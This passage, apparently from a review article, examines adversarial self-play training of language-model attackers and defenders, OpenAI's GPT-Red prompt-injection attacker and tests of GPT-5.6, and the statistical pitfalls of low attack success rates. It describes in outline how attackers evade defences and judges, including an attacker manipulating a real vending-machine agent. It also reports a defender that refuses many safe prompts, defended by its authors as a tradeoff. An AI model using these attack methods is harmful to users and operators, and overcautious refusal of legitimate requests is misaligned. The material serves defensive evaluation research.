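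For these, they built a version with separate roles. They froze the original model and trained two adapters (small sets of added weights), one to attack and one to defend. Each attacker then wrote attacks for 100 harmful requests, which were tested on the untrained model with GPT-5.4 as the judge. At 3 billion parameters, the Self-RedTeam attacker succeeded 18% of the time and the separate attacker 35%. At 7 billion, the figures were 9% and 24%. Both attackers faced the same defender, so the difference comes from the attackers. With only 100 requests, each figure could be several points off, but chance is unlikely to explain gaps this wide.

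If the Self-RedTeam attacker is this weak, some of the fall in its success rate during training comes from its own weakness rather than a better defender. La Malfa and colleagues also played the two systems against each other. Self-RedTeam attackers succeeded against the separately trained defenders 6% of the time at both 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The separately trained attackers succeeded against Self-RedTeam defenders 17% of the time at 3 billion parameters and 18% at 7 billion. The two matchups differ in both attacker and defender, so these results don't show how much of the gap comes from each.

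Stronger attackers did not reliably produce safer defenders. At 3 billion parameters, the version with separate adapters failed on 72.1% of disguised harmful requests, much better than Self-RedTeam's 88.5%. At 14 billion it did worse than Self-RedTeam, failing on 70.6% against 66.1%, and it failed on plain harmful requests slightly more often than the untrained model. The comparison is not like for like, because Self-RedTeam retrains the whole model while the adapters add only 1% to 3% to its weights. Some adapter runs also became unstable and ended in nonsensical output. The experiments therefore support the claim that the shared-weight attacker is weak, at least in the smaller models, but give only mixed support to the idea that its weakness makes the defender worse.

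The two papers also disagree about how safe the same models are. On DAN, a published collection of jailbreak prompts, Liu and colleagues report a 21.7% attack success rate for the original 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and 10.6% after self-play. La Malfa and colleagues report 64.7% and 46.7%. Both teams used the same unaltered public release as the original model, so at least the gap between its two scores must come from how they ran or judged the test. Both found that self-play lowered the attack success rate, but a developer with a release threshold of, say, 20% would have passed the trained model only on Liu and colleagues' figures.

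### Attackers that narrow as they improve

Other projects give each role its own model. La Malfa and colleagues describe MAGIC as separating the attacker from the defender and updating all the weights of both. AdvGame, the online game in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, also uses two models, as does AdvGRPO, the system in *Learning to Attack and Defend*. The GRPO algorithm in AdvGRPO compares each attempt with a group of other attempts at the same task.

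Separate weights don't prevent collapse. To track the loss of variety that AdvGRPO's developers had reported, Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen attacker against Phi-4-mini, a smaller Microsoft model. In each round, the attacker updated twice and the defender once. Before each of its updates, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests. It was rewarded only for success, not for variety, and each attack was scored relative to the others on the same request. A rare success among failures therefore earned a large reward, while the attacker learned nothing from a group of attacks that all succeeded or all failed.

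To measure variety, Tava converted each attack into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar content lie close together. He averaged the distance between attacks on the same request, then divided that average by the untrained attacker's. A ratio of 1 means the attacker has kept its original variety, and 0.75 means it has lost a quarter of it.

Before training, he set a criterion for calling an attacker less diverse. The whole 95% confidence interval had to lie below 0.75, and the attacker had to remain effective, which included raising its first-attempt success by at least ten percentage points. He did three training runs and checked each after rounds 4, 8 and 12. None met the criterion at round 4 or round 8, though one narrowly missed it at round 8, with an interval that reached 0.754. All three met it at round 12, with values of 0.61 to 0.63.

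The result is less clear than that sequence suggests, because Tava looked at the data before deciding when to stop. Late in training, he saw intervals below 0.75 in all three runs and chose to end after round 12, partly because of his budget. Stopping this way makes a positive finding more likely, so he warns that the intervals are nominal. The attacks had also become longer, and longer attacks tend to lie closer together even before any training. When he compared only attacks of similar length, the final values rose to between 0.68 and 0.72, and their intervals extended above 0.75 but stayed below 1. The attackers did lose variety, but it is uncertain whether they lost a full quarter of it.

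The attackers lost variety as their first-attempt success rate against the untrained defender rose from between 0% and 4% to between 58% and 85%. The decline in variety was uneven, so results from a single checkpoint would have depended heavily on which one was chosen. In two runs, variety increased at first, in one case to 1.66 times its starting level, and one run recovered from 0.66 to 0.83 before falling again.

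These runs had no comparison group, so they could not show what caused the narrowing. A second study, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), compared three versions of the training. The defender kept learning in the first, stayed frozen in the second, and kept learning in the third while the attacker learned at half the normal rate.

| | Learning defender | Frozen defender | Learning defender, attacker at half rate |
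|---|---|---|---|
| Variety kept after 12 attacker updates | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| Variety kept after 24 attacker updates | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| Successful training attacks, updates 21 to 24 | 57–65% | 51–67% | 25–35% |

In this experiment, a learning defender delayed the attacker's loss of variety by about six updates but did not prevent it. After 12 updates, the attacker facing a frozen defender had lost half of its variety, while the co-trained attacker's loss was too small to distinguish from none. That result agrees with Liu and colleagues, who found that an attacker trained against a fixed defender collapsed and that self-play kept its variety. After 24 updates, the difference between the two attackers had almost disappeared.

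Tava planned measurements only up to update 12 and continued after seeing those results, so the later half of the evidence is exploratory. Each version also had only one run. The co-trained and frozen versions had identical settings for their first two updates, yet their variety already differed by 0.16 by then. The large gap at update 12 and the near-equality at update 24 are therefore only suggestive.

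The records suggest that the reward is the likely source. In the three earlier runs, successful attacks were more alike than the full set of attacks at all 72 updates. In the new runs, an attack that resembled a recent success was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed than one that didn't. An attacker rewarded only for success will tend to write more of whatever has just worked, whether or not the defender is learning. Tava did not test this by changing the reward. He also can't say whether the favoured attacks exploit the defender or are only marked as successes by the judge, a single classifier whose decisions no human checked.

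The co-trained run also shows that a training metric can mislead. The defender learned from pairs of responses, each containing a refusal and the harmful answer that an attack had drawn out. From round 8 onwards, its accuracy on the last 20 pairs of each update was 100%, but over the attacker's last four updates, 57% to 65% of its attacks still succeeded.

The two results are compatible because "accuracy" here measures improvement over the original model. A pair counts as correct if the defender favours the refusal over the harmful answer by more than the original model did. If the original model was 100 times more likely to give the harmful answer than the refusal, and training reduced this to 20 times, the pair would count as correct even though the defender would still comply almost every time. Each defender update also lasted only about 12 steps and used at most 64 successful attacks,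 and the attacker then wrote new ones.

By the end, 83% to 88% of the co-trained attacker's attacks began with the same four words. Over the last six updates, attacks with the most common opening succeeded 62% of the time. The attacker had largely stopped using other attacks, even though they still succeeded 52% of the time.

The success rate measured in the last round can be low even when the defender is still easy to attack. Suppose 85% of the attacks share one pattern and the defender learns to block only that pattern. The other 15% would still succeed about 52% of the time, but the measured success rate would fall from about 60% to 0.15 × 52%, or about 8%. A single defender update aimed at the pattern would be enough to cause this. It did not happen in Tava's run, where the final success rate stayed high and would have given any developer reason not to release the model.

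An attacker's return to an old style of attack is not enough to show cycling, because the defender may not have reopened an old weakness. The attacker facing the frozen defender alternated between two styles of attack, although the defender never changed.

### OpenAI's GPT-Red

The largest published run produced GPT-Red, OpenAI's internal attacker. Its main task is prompt injection against models that use tools. At each step of the method Wallace and colleagues describe, the training system chooses an ordinary task, such as searching the web or editing code, and a defender to carry it out. The system gives the attacker a harmful goal and a place to put an attack, such as the body of an email or one search result. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender and revises it based on the result. It submits a final version when it judges the attack good enough or runs out of time.

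Automatic checks then reject any attack that breaks the rules, such as one that alters files a real outsider could not reach, and the attacker earns nothing for it. The system inserts valid attacks and lets the defender carry on. The attacker earns reward if it achieves its goal, and the defender earns reward for resisting the attack and finishing the original task. Both models then update. The drafts don't count towards the reward.

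The attacker gets a limited number of tries at the defender, but it sometimes has access to everything the defender did in response, and often to the probability the defender assigned to each piece of text. Outsiders may have less information, so GPT-Red could be a harder opponent in this respect.

Wallace and colleagues studied the training dynamics in smaller experiments, with an attacker built from a model that had not been trained to refuse and a defender from the GPT-5 series. The attacker tried to make the defender break instructions that should have taken priority. Its success rate repeatedly rose when it found a strategy that worked and fell as the defender learned to resist, and the attacker then moved on to another strategy. More complex attacks appeared only later in training.

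Because the results rise and fall during the run, the last-round result depends on when the run stops, as in the three-attack game. The rise and fall alone doesn't show whether the two sides are improving or repeating earlier strategies.

The cross-play results suggest real progress. Wallace and colleagues ran saved attackers against saved defenders and found that later attackers did better against nearly all of them, improving almost steadily. An attacker that kept switching between old strategies would not improve this way. The defender's performance on separate tests also rose more or less steadily and ended higher than after training against attackers that didn't learn. In the terms of the previous section, the game looks mostly transitive. That conclusion covers only the attacks these attackers could write, on one kind of task, and it comes from the small experiments, not the run that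 produced GPT-Red.

In the experiments, an attacker facing a single defender also often collapsed into using a narrow class of attacks. When the defenders were frozen, the attacker did worse against defenders it had not trained on and was more likely to collapse. To prevent this, OpenAI trained the attacker against many defenders with different strengths, so that no single attack would work on all of them. In a test with nine frozen defenders, attacks that beat one did not always beat the others, which suggests that the attacker was looking for weaknesses specific to each defender. Tava's attackers, which faced only one defender, also narrowed their range of attacks. His result is consistent with what OpenAI saw with one defender, but it doesn't show how well training against many defenders works over a long run.

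For the full run, OpenAI started GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and trained it against GPT-5.5 and earlier models. The training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model. OpenAI then tested GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 in a recreation of a 2025 public competition in which people had tried to plant prompt injections for AI agents. In a post about the work, OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human competitors in 13%. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red also manipulated a real vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. The paper cautions that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider.

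### How OpenAI tested GPT-5.6

OpenAI then used GPT-Red to write attacks for training GPT-5.6. Weaker predecessors of GPT-Red had already helped train earlier models. To test whether GPT-5.6 had learned more than how to resist the attacks it was trained on, Wallace and colleagues kept several things out of its training.

They measured how often each attack in a set from GPT-Red succeeded against a defender over repeated trials, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back one dataset from each broad area, such as web search, and withheld one entire area, agentic coding, in which the model edits files and runs commands. The stronger attacks come from the same source as the training data and differ mainly in difficulty, while the coding tasks put the model in a setting where it has had no practice against GPT-Red.

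They also gave GPT-Red access to GPT-5.6 and let it attack afresh in the recreated competition. A further test used direct prompt injections, in which a user's message, not a planted document, tries to override the developer's instructions. Finally, they replayed the attacks that people had written for the original competition. The results differ enormously:

| Test of GPT-5.6 | How often the model failed |
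|---|---|
| Stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks, withheld datasets, agentic coding | from 11% to just under 50% |
| GPT-Red attacking afresh in the recreated competition | below 4% |
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | 0.05% |
| Replayed human attacks | 0%, after a person corrected one misjudged case |

The 0.05% figure in OpenAI's post is close to a last-round result, because it comes from testing the latest attacker against a defender that had since trained on that attacker's attacks. It is not GPT-5.6's general failure rate. On the hold-outs, the model resisted only between just over 50% and 89% of attacks.

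The hold-out figures aren't necessarily the true ones either. They include indirect injections, which are a different problem from direct ones, and some cover attacks chosen because they had worked before. Wallace and colleagues add that ambiguous cases and labelling errors keep any model from a perfect score, so some of the counted failures may not be real. The lower figures average over all of GPT-Red's attempts, including the weak ones. An adversary who had found a few strong attacks would not send the weak ones too, so a test on strong attacks is more relevant to that kind of adversary.

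The 4% is also a success rate per attempt, not per goal. If every attempt had an independent 4% chance, an adversary who made 50 attempts would have about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. But the successes may cluster in a few scenarios, in which case most goals would stay out of reach however often someone tried. The average can't show which is true. The recreated competition also left out the additional safeguards around OpenAI's products, so real attackers would presumably find it harder to succeed.

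The improvement over earlier models looks real. GPT-Red's success rate in the recreated competition fell with every model from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6. An early version of GPT-Red also discovered a class of direct injection attacks, of which GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. OpenAI also says that GPT-5.6's ordinary abilities did not suffer and that tests for excessive refusal showed no sign that its robustness came from declining legitimate requests.

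The evaluation's main weakness is that the defender trained last. GPT-Red trained against models up to GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 trained on its attacks after GPT-Red's own training had ended. In the recreated competition, GPT-Red could still adjust an attack after seeing GPT-5.6's response, which makes the test much better than a fixed list of prompts. But it had not updated its weights against GPT-5.6 the way it had against the older models. Some of the drop in attack success between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 may reflect that lack of training, much as attack success in the three-attack game stays low only until the attacker adapts.

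OpenAI plans to train stronger versions of GPT-Red. Testing GPT-5.6 against a version trained to attack it, before changing the defender further, would show how low the attack success rate stays. The current figures come from OpenAI, which built the attacker, the defender and the recreated competition, and made the measurements. It sensibly keeps GPT-Red internal to prevent misuse, but this means outside researchers can't use the same attacker to check the results.

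## What does a low attack success rate in the last round tell us?

A 3% attack success rate in the last round might come from a robust defender. It might also come from an attacker that has stopped improving, a defender that has learned to block only this attacker, a judge that overlooks harmful answers, a model that refuses nearly everything, or luck. A developer can check for each of these, mostly with models and data it already has. It first needs to know whether the attacker or the defender trained last.

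### Which side moved last

In the three-attack game, the same process gives an attack success rate of 5% just after a defender update and 60% just after an attacker update. Trained models can show a similar effect. In *Peer Pressure*, Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained a population of guards against a population of attackers. The guards screened a chatbot's incoming prompts, and the attackers rewrote harmful requests to get past the guards and draw a harmful answer. The final attacker succeeded 31.5% of the time against a guard saved halfway through training and 9.3% of the time against the final guard. An attacker saved halfway through succeeded only 6.4% of the time against the final guard.

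Those checkpoints are half a training run apart, so a single update will usually matter less. In Tava's co-trained run, it hardly mattered. Attacks that resembled a recent success did better than other attacks by 14.1 percentage points just after a defender update, and by 12.7 points when the defender had not changed. If the updates had blocked the attacks that had just worked, that advantage should have been smaller after an update.

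A training loop often ends with a defender update, because the developer wants to fix the weaknesses exposed by the last attacks. Reporting the attack success rate before and after that update would help. A large drop may be a real improvement, but it also means that much of the final result depends on one update that the attacker has not yet trained against.

### Six explanations and how to test them

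| Explanation for a low rate | Check |
|---|---|
| Robust defender | The rate stays low under all the checks below |
| Weak or collapsed attacker | Run the attacker against an older or unprotected model |
| Defender fitted to this attacker | Run other attack methods against the defender |
| Lenient judge | Have a second judge, or people, score the same answers |
| Over-refusal | Send harmless requests that resemble attacks |
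| Chance | Test again with a new sample of attacks |

A low attack success rate can have several explanations at once, so finding one does not rule out the others. Even a model that passes every check may be vulnerable to an attack that nobody tried.

### A weak attacker

The success rate against the current defender is a poor way to judge an attacker. In Pahwa and colleagues' experiment, it averaged 11% and showed no significant trend over training, which could also happen if both models had stopped learning. But the attacker's success rate rose from 14% to 41% against the guard from the start of training, and from 12.4% to 27.8% against WildGuard, a published guard that took no part in the training. So the attacker was improving, and its success rate against the current defender stayed flat because the guards were improving too. The defender's training reward would not have shown whether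 the attacker was improving, since it keeps rising even when the attacker stalls.

A developer can run the same check by testing the last attacker on an old checkpoint with known weaknesses. If the attacker rarely succeeds there either, its failures against the release candidate are almost no evidence that the candidate is safe. In Kaur's numerical example, an attack procedure would succeed against an unsafe model 90% of the time and against a safe one 10% of the time, so a single failure divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. The example compares this with a fixed set of prompts that draws a harmful answer from the unsafe model 0.1% of the time and from the safe one 0.05% of the time. With those prompts, the developer would need about 4,400 harmless answers to reduce the odds by the same factor. A high success rate against the unsafe model isn't enough, though. If the procedure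 also succeeded against the safe model 90% of the time, a failure would not be evidence for either.

In a layered defence, an attack may fail before the layer under test has done anything. *ACEA* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes a platform that pits an attacker against a defence, with a shared target model. When the defence blocks an attack, the platform still generates the target's answer and scores it without delivering it, which shows how strong the attack was. In one 30-round run, a deliberately minimal defence had a perfect defence rate even though it blocked nothing, because the target model refused all 30 attacks unaided. This is a good result for the product as a whole, but it gives no evidence that the defence works. If a developer later put the same defence in front of a weaker model, attacks could succeed.

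### A defender fitted to one attacker

A strong attacker can still give a misleading result if the defender has learned to resist its usual attacks. In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested this by training two defenders from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained the first on successful attacks from an attacker that had learned by reinforcement learning, without seeing any known jailbreaks. They trained the second in the same way on attacks from PAIR, which refines a prompt over repeated tries. Then they attacked both defenders with PAIR and other published methods.

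Their main measure is a harm score between 0 and 1. A refusal scores zero. Any other answer gets a rating from 1 to 5 for how convincing it is (c) and for how specific it is (s), and its score is (c + s − 2)/8. These are the average scores on one of their two sets of harmful requests:

| Attack method | Before training | Defender trained on PAIR attacks | Defender trained on CHASE attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
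| PAIR | 0.629 | 0.080 | 0.451 |
| TAP | 0.575 | 0.522 | 0.310 |
| AutoDAN | 0.618 | 0.539 | 0.304 |
| PAP | 0.472 | 0.477 | 0.241 |

Testing the PAIR-trained defender only with PAIR would show an 87% reduction in harm, but against PAP, which relies on persuasion, the defender was no better than before training. The CHASE-trained defender did much worse than the PAIR-trained one on the PAIR test but much better on the other three. A last-round result resembles the PAIR-trained defender's result against PAIR, because the same attacker is used to generate the training data and to test the defender.

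### What counts as a success

Markasserithodi and colleagues continued for two more iterations. In each, they trained the attacker against the previous defender and then retrained the defender on the attacks that worked. Averaged over both sets of requests, the results were:

| Iteration | CHASE attacker's success rate | Harm score of its attacks | Harm score of five other attack methods |
|---|---|---|---|
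| 1 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.272 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.162 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.115 |

The attacker's success rate rose each round while its harm score fell. The two measures diverged because the success rate here counts every answer that isn't a refusal, however useless. Dividing the harm score by the success rate gives the average quality of a successful attack, which fell from 0.92 to 0.29. The defender was refusing less often but giving vaguer and less convincing answers.

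The right measure for a release decision depends on the type of harm, because vagueness may make an answer to a request for weapon instructions harmless but doesn't stop a message from being a threat.

The last column is the best evidence that the defender improved, since none of the five methods took part in its training. Their average fell from 0.479 before any training to 0.115, but the results varied widely. After the third iteration, PAIR still scored 0.278 on one set of requests and got something other than a refusal 55% of the time. An adversary can choose the method that works best, so PAIR's result is more relevant than the average. Markasserithodi and colleagues also interpret the shrinking gains as a sign that the game is converging, but three iterations are too few to establish that.

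The judge and the denominator can change a result just as much. Pahwa and colleagues tested their final guard on 1,725 prompts from a public test set. They used two judges that had not supplied the training signal, because a rate based on the reward model's own judgments partly measures that model.

| How they counted | Attack success without a guard | Attack success with the guard |
|---|---|---|
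| First judge, all prompts | 36.0% | 4.6% |
| Second judge, all prompts | 37.1% | 5.3% |
| First judge, harmful prompts only | 72.0% | 9.2% |

With a release threshold of 5%, the same guard passes on the rate in the first row and fails on the rates in the other two. The third rate is about twice the first because roughly half the prompts were harmless and could never count as successful attacks.

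A judge makes two kinds of error. If t is the true success rate, h the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and f the share of harmless ones that it wrongly counts, then

measured rate = t × h + (1 − t) × f.

If the true attack success rate is 10%, a judge that catches only 40% of harmful answers and raises no false alarms gives a measured rate of 4%. When harmful answers are rare, false alarms distort the measured rate more than missed harmful answers do. If the true rate is 0.1%, a judge that catches every harmful answer but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones gives a measured rate of about 1.1%.

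Developers can easily check for false alarms by having a person read the few attacks counted as successes, as OpenAI did with the replayed human attacks on GPT-5.6. This check can only lower the measured rate. To find harmful answers that the judge missed, someone has to read a random sample of the attacks counted as failures, which is slower and turns up fewer errors for the effort.

Attacks on code can be tested by running an exploit, which is a firmer standard than any available for most harmful text. In the main part of their study, Pahwa and colleagues had attackers hide security weaknesses in software changes, and counted an attack only if a real exploit ran against the changed program. They compared this standard with a tool that only reads the code, using 600 changes. The tool missed 19 of the 409 that were exploitable and flagged 35 of the 191 that were not.

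### Refusals

The CHASE defender lost some usefulness, although it refused none of 100 ordinary requests. When Markasserithodi and colleagues tested it on the 250 safe prompts of XSTest, which sound dangerous but aren't, it answered only 44.4%. It answered 8% of harmless questions set in games or fiction. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversational quality, fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10.

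They defend this as a reasonable tradeoff because jailbreaks so often use fictional settings. That may be right for some products, but a writing assistant that behaved this way would be close to useless. They report these figures only for the first iteration, so some of the later fall in harm scores may have come from even more refusals of safe requests. Pahwa and colleagues' guard increased such refusals much less, from 2.1% to 3.8% of safe XSTest prompts, so over-refusal is unlikely to explain its low attack success rate.

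### Chance

Pahwa and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment in which neither model's weights changed. Each side adapted only by keeping written notes on what had worked. The attacker hid a real weakness in 20 of the 36 rounds and got nine of these weaknesses past the reviewer, a success rate of 45%. In successive blocks of six rounds, its success rate was 50%, 25%, 75%, 67%, 50% and 0%.

The attack success rate in the last block was zero, but that block contained only three real attacks. An attacker that still succeeded 45% of the time would fail three times in a row with probability 0.55³, or about 17%. Pahwa and colleagues therefore don't claim that the process converged. A developer who could stop after any block would have been even more likely to get a flattering result. Given the number of attacks in each block, an attacker with a constant 45% success rate would have at least one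 block with no successes about 64% of the time.

If none of n independent attacks succeeds and n is large, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is about 3/n. The chance of no successes is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the true success rate, and the bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np), which equals 0.05 when np is about 3. After 300 failed attacks, the rate could still be 1%. The approximation is poor for very small samples. After three failed attacks, the exact bound is 63%, which rules out very little.

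To show with 95% confidence that the attack success rate is below 5%, a developer needs 59 attacks with no successes, 93 with at most one, or 208 with at most five. A good model will often fail the smallest test. If its true rate is 2%, it has only a 30% chance of passing, compared with about 76% for the 208-attack test. A larger test therefore makes the developer less likely to reject a good model, while still limiting the risk of accepting a bad one.

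These figures assume independent attacks. A collapsed attacker writes variations on a theme, and if one fails, the next will probably fail too. As a rough correction, statisticians divide the number of attacks by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of attacks in each group of similar ones and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With 1,000 attacks in groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is about 182, and the upper bound after a clean result rises from 0.3% to about 1.6%. Palia and colleagues include the treatment of such clustering among the things that any claim about how often a failure occurs must address.

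### Many attempts at a low rate

GPT-Red's direct prompt injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 0.05% of the time, or once in 2,000 attempts. An adversary who makes 1,000 independent attempts at that rate has a chance of

1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰ = 39%

of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and the error can go either way. An adversary who learns from each failure will do better than 39%. One whose account the provider closes after 20 suspicious messages will do worse.

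As with GPT-Red's 4% result in the recreated competition, the successes may also cluster in a few goals. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) handles this by treating the chance of success as unknown and modelling it with a beta distribution. The distribution has two parameters, α and β, and its average is α/(α + β). The expected share of goals reached within N attempts is

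1 − [β(β + 1)…(β + N − 1)] / [(α + β)(α + β + 1)…(α + β + N − 1)].

For a fixed average, a smaller α means that fewer goals account for more of the successes. With an average of 0.05% and 1,000 attempts per goal, the formula gives:

| How success varies between goals | Goals reached within 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|
| Every goal is equally hard | 39% |
| A minority of goals is much easier (α = 0.1) | 16% |
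| A tiny minority accounts for nearly all successes (α = 0.01) | 4% |

A developer that tries each goal once learns the average success rate but not how much the rate varies between goals. To tell which row applies, it has to attack the same goals repeatedly.

Anyone reporting an attack success rate also has to state how they combine repeated attempts at the same goal. Normally a goal counts as reached if any attempt succeeds. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses a stricter count, in which every attempt must succeed, to measure how reliable an attack is. If each attempt independently has a 50% chance of success, ten attempts give a success rate of 99.9% on the first count and 0.1% on the second. The first count is the right one for an adversary who needs to succeed only once, because the stricter count would make almost any defender look safe.

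### Stopping at a good moment

Suppose the defender never improves, the true attack success rate is 10% in each of ten rounds, and the developer tests each round with 100 independent attacks. The measured rate still varies by chance, and the lowest of the ten averages about 5.7%. A developer who keeps the checkpoint with the lowest measured rate will therefore report, on average, only slightly more than half the true rate.

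Stopping early causes the same problem. A model with a true rate of 10% has a 5.8% chance of showing five or fewer successes in one test of 100 attacks. If the developer stops at the first round that meets this standard, the chance that the model passes at some point in ten rounds is

1 − (1 − 0.058)¹⁰ = 45%.

When it does pass, its reported rate averages 4.4%.

This can happen without any dishonesty, because a low attack success rate is a natural reason to stop training, as it was in MART. Shen and colleagues' platform lets users end a run once the attack success rate or the defence rate over the last N rounds reaches a target. Their reports include the condition that ended the run, so readers can at least see the problem.

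The simplest remedy is to freeze the chosen checkpoint and test it on a new sample of attacks. In the example, the model has about a 2.6% chance of passing both the original rule and a new test with the same threshold. The developer must accept the new result even if the model fails, because drawing samples until one passes would again let the model pass by chance. In their code experiments, Pahwa and colleagues similarly choose the checkpoint on validation data and report its results on software that wasn't used to choose it. A new sample from the same attacker corrects only for chance, so if the attacker is weak, the second result will be just as misleading as the first.

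Another remedy is to fix the stopping rule in advance and account for how many times the model is tested. The developer could commit to testing only round 10, which keeps the chance of a wrong pass at 5.8%. Or it could test every round but allow no more than two successes in 100. A model with a true rate of 10% would then have about a 1.9% chance of passing at least one round. The stricter standard would also fail many good models, since one with a true rate of 3% would meet it in any given round only 42% of the time.

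### Tests that allow peeking

Some statistical tests remain valid however often the developer looks at the results. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) develop such tests for audits, such as red teaming, in which people choose each test case after seeing earlier results. They note that someone who keeps checking the p-value of an ordinary test will eventually get a significant result even if there is nothing to find.

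Their method works like a series of bets. To show that attacks succeed less than 5% of the time, the developer starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against the claim that the rate is 5% or more. A simple version compares 5% with a hoped-for rate of 1%. Each failed attack multiplies the money by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042, and each successful one multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. If the true rate is 5%, the expected multiplier is

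0.95 × 1.042 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 1,

so on average the bet makes nothing. At higher rates it loses money. A theorem known as Ville's inequality then says that the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1/20. The developer can look after every attack and stop as soon as it has 20 units, and the risk of a wrong pass is still no more than 5%.

This takes 73 failed attacks in a row, compared with 59 for a test of fixed size. Each successful attack raises the number of failures required by about 39. Being able to stop at any time adds modestly to the number of attacks needed, but how much it adds depends on the method. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026), which deals with false statements rather than attacks, uses a more general bound that also holds at every sample size. With that bound, showing a rate below 5% would take about 1,200 failed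 attacks in a row.

The guarantee covers repeated looks at the results for one defender. If the developer retrains the defender, the test has to start again, because the earlier bets were about the old version. If the developer tests ten checkpoints this way, each one could pass wrongly, so the developer would need to require 200 units for each to keep the overall risk of a wrong pass at 5%.

Zhou and colleagues test two separate claims. The first is that the model has no failure mode, meaning that no sufficiently common group of inputs has performance below a set threshold. The second is that this particular auditor will eventually find such a group. Evidence against the second claim means that the model has passed this audit, but it supports the first claim only if the auditor would find a failure mode whenever one exists, given a large enough budget. An attacker that has collapsed to a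 few kinds of attack doesn't meet that condition, so a valid test can confirm that its success rate is low without showing that the defender is robust.

### Forecasting rare failures

A model in public use may answer millions of requests, far more than anyone can test. Kaur calculates how little we learn about very rare harms when tests find no harmful answers. If the harm rate is either about 1 in 70,000 or half that, even 100,000 tests without a harmful answer would only halve the odds in favour of the higher rate, and they would shift the odds less for rarer harms.

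Forecasting methods are meant to get around this by measuring each request's chance of causing a failure, which may be small but measurable even if the request has never drawn a harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates these chances for a set of test requests and uses the ten highest to predict the highest chance in a much larger set. The method relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, and assumes that the logarithm of the highest chance follows a power law in the number of requests.

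In an invented example, the worst of 100 requests has a chance of e⁻¹⁶, about 1 in 9 million, of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of 10,000 has a chance of e⁻⁸, about 1 in 3,000. The exponent halved when the number of requests grew a hundredfold. If the pattern continues, the worst of a million requests will have a chance of e⁻⁴, about 1 in 55. The forecast gives a clear warning even if none of the first 10,000 requests produced a harmful answer in testing. But according to the paper, using only ten values makes the forecasts sensitive to which requests happen to be in the test set, and the set may be too small to reveal how the extremes behave.

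*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) asks how likely it is that at least one of n future requests will carry a risk above some limit τ. If F is the share of requests with a risk at or below τ, the answer is

1 − Fⁿ.

For example, if one request in 10,000 exceeds the limit, a set of 10,000 new requests has a 63% chance of including at least one that does. The paper tests the idea on 7,725 requests, made by paraphrasing 309 originals 25 times each. It uses 30% of them to make the forecast and treats the rest as requests received in deployment.

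Both methods could tell us more than a last-round success rate of zero, because they can distinguish a defender that barely resists the attacks from one that resists them easily. But they forecast what will happen with more requests of the kind already tested. If the last attacker wrote the test requests, the forecast applies to more requests from that attacker. It may be far too low for an adversary who searches for a new kind of attack, because that adversary's requests come from a different distribution.

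## Do defences that passed their last test survive a new attacker?

Most of the defences that researchers have retested did not survive a new attacker. Their developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks designed for each defence usually succeeded. Few of these defences came from co-evolving training, but the evidence for them was of the same kind as a last-round result because it came from attacks the developer already had.

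### Twelve defences retested

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most of the original tests had used a fixed list of attacks or a general-purpose attack method with little computing power. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and USENIX Security, a leading computer-security conference, accepted the paper for 2026.

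All the new attacks followed the same loop. The attacker proposes an attack, scores the defended system's response and uses the most promising attempts to write the next ones. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways. Gradient methods use the model's internals to find changes that help the attack. Reinforcement learning updates the attacker's weights. In the search method, a language model rewrites the best earlier attempts. In a public competition, people carried out the loop by hand.

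The budgets were moderate. The reinforcement-learning attacker had 32 sessions of five tries on each test case, and the search method had up to 800 queries. More than 500 people entered the competition, which had 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. For each defence, the team chose the automated method that seemed most likely to work:

| Type of defence | How it works | Success of the new automated attacks |
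|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds instructions that restate the user's task or mark which text to trust | Above 95% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, 98% for RPO |
| Training | Trains the model on known attacks | 96% for Meta-SecAlign, 100% for Circuit Breakers, every case tried for StruQ |
| Filtering | Screens text with a separate detector | Above 90% for Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, 71% for PIGuard |
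| Secret knowledge | Runs a hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | 76% for MELON, or 95% if the attacker knew its design; every case tried for Data Sentinel |

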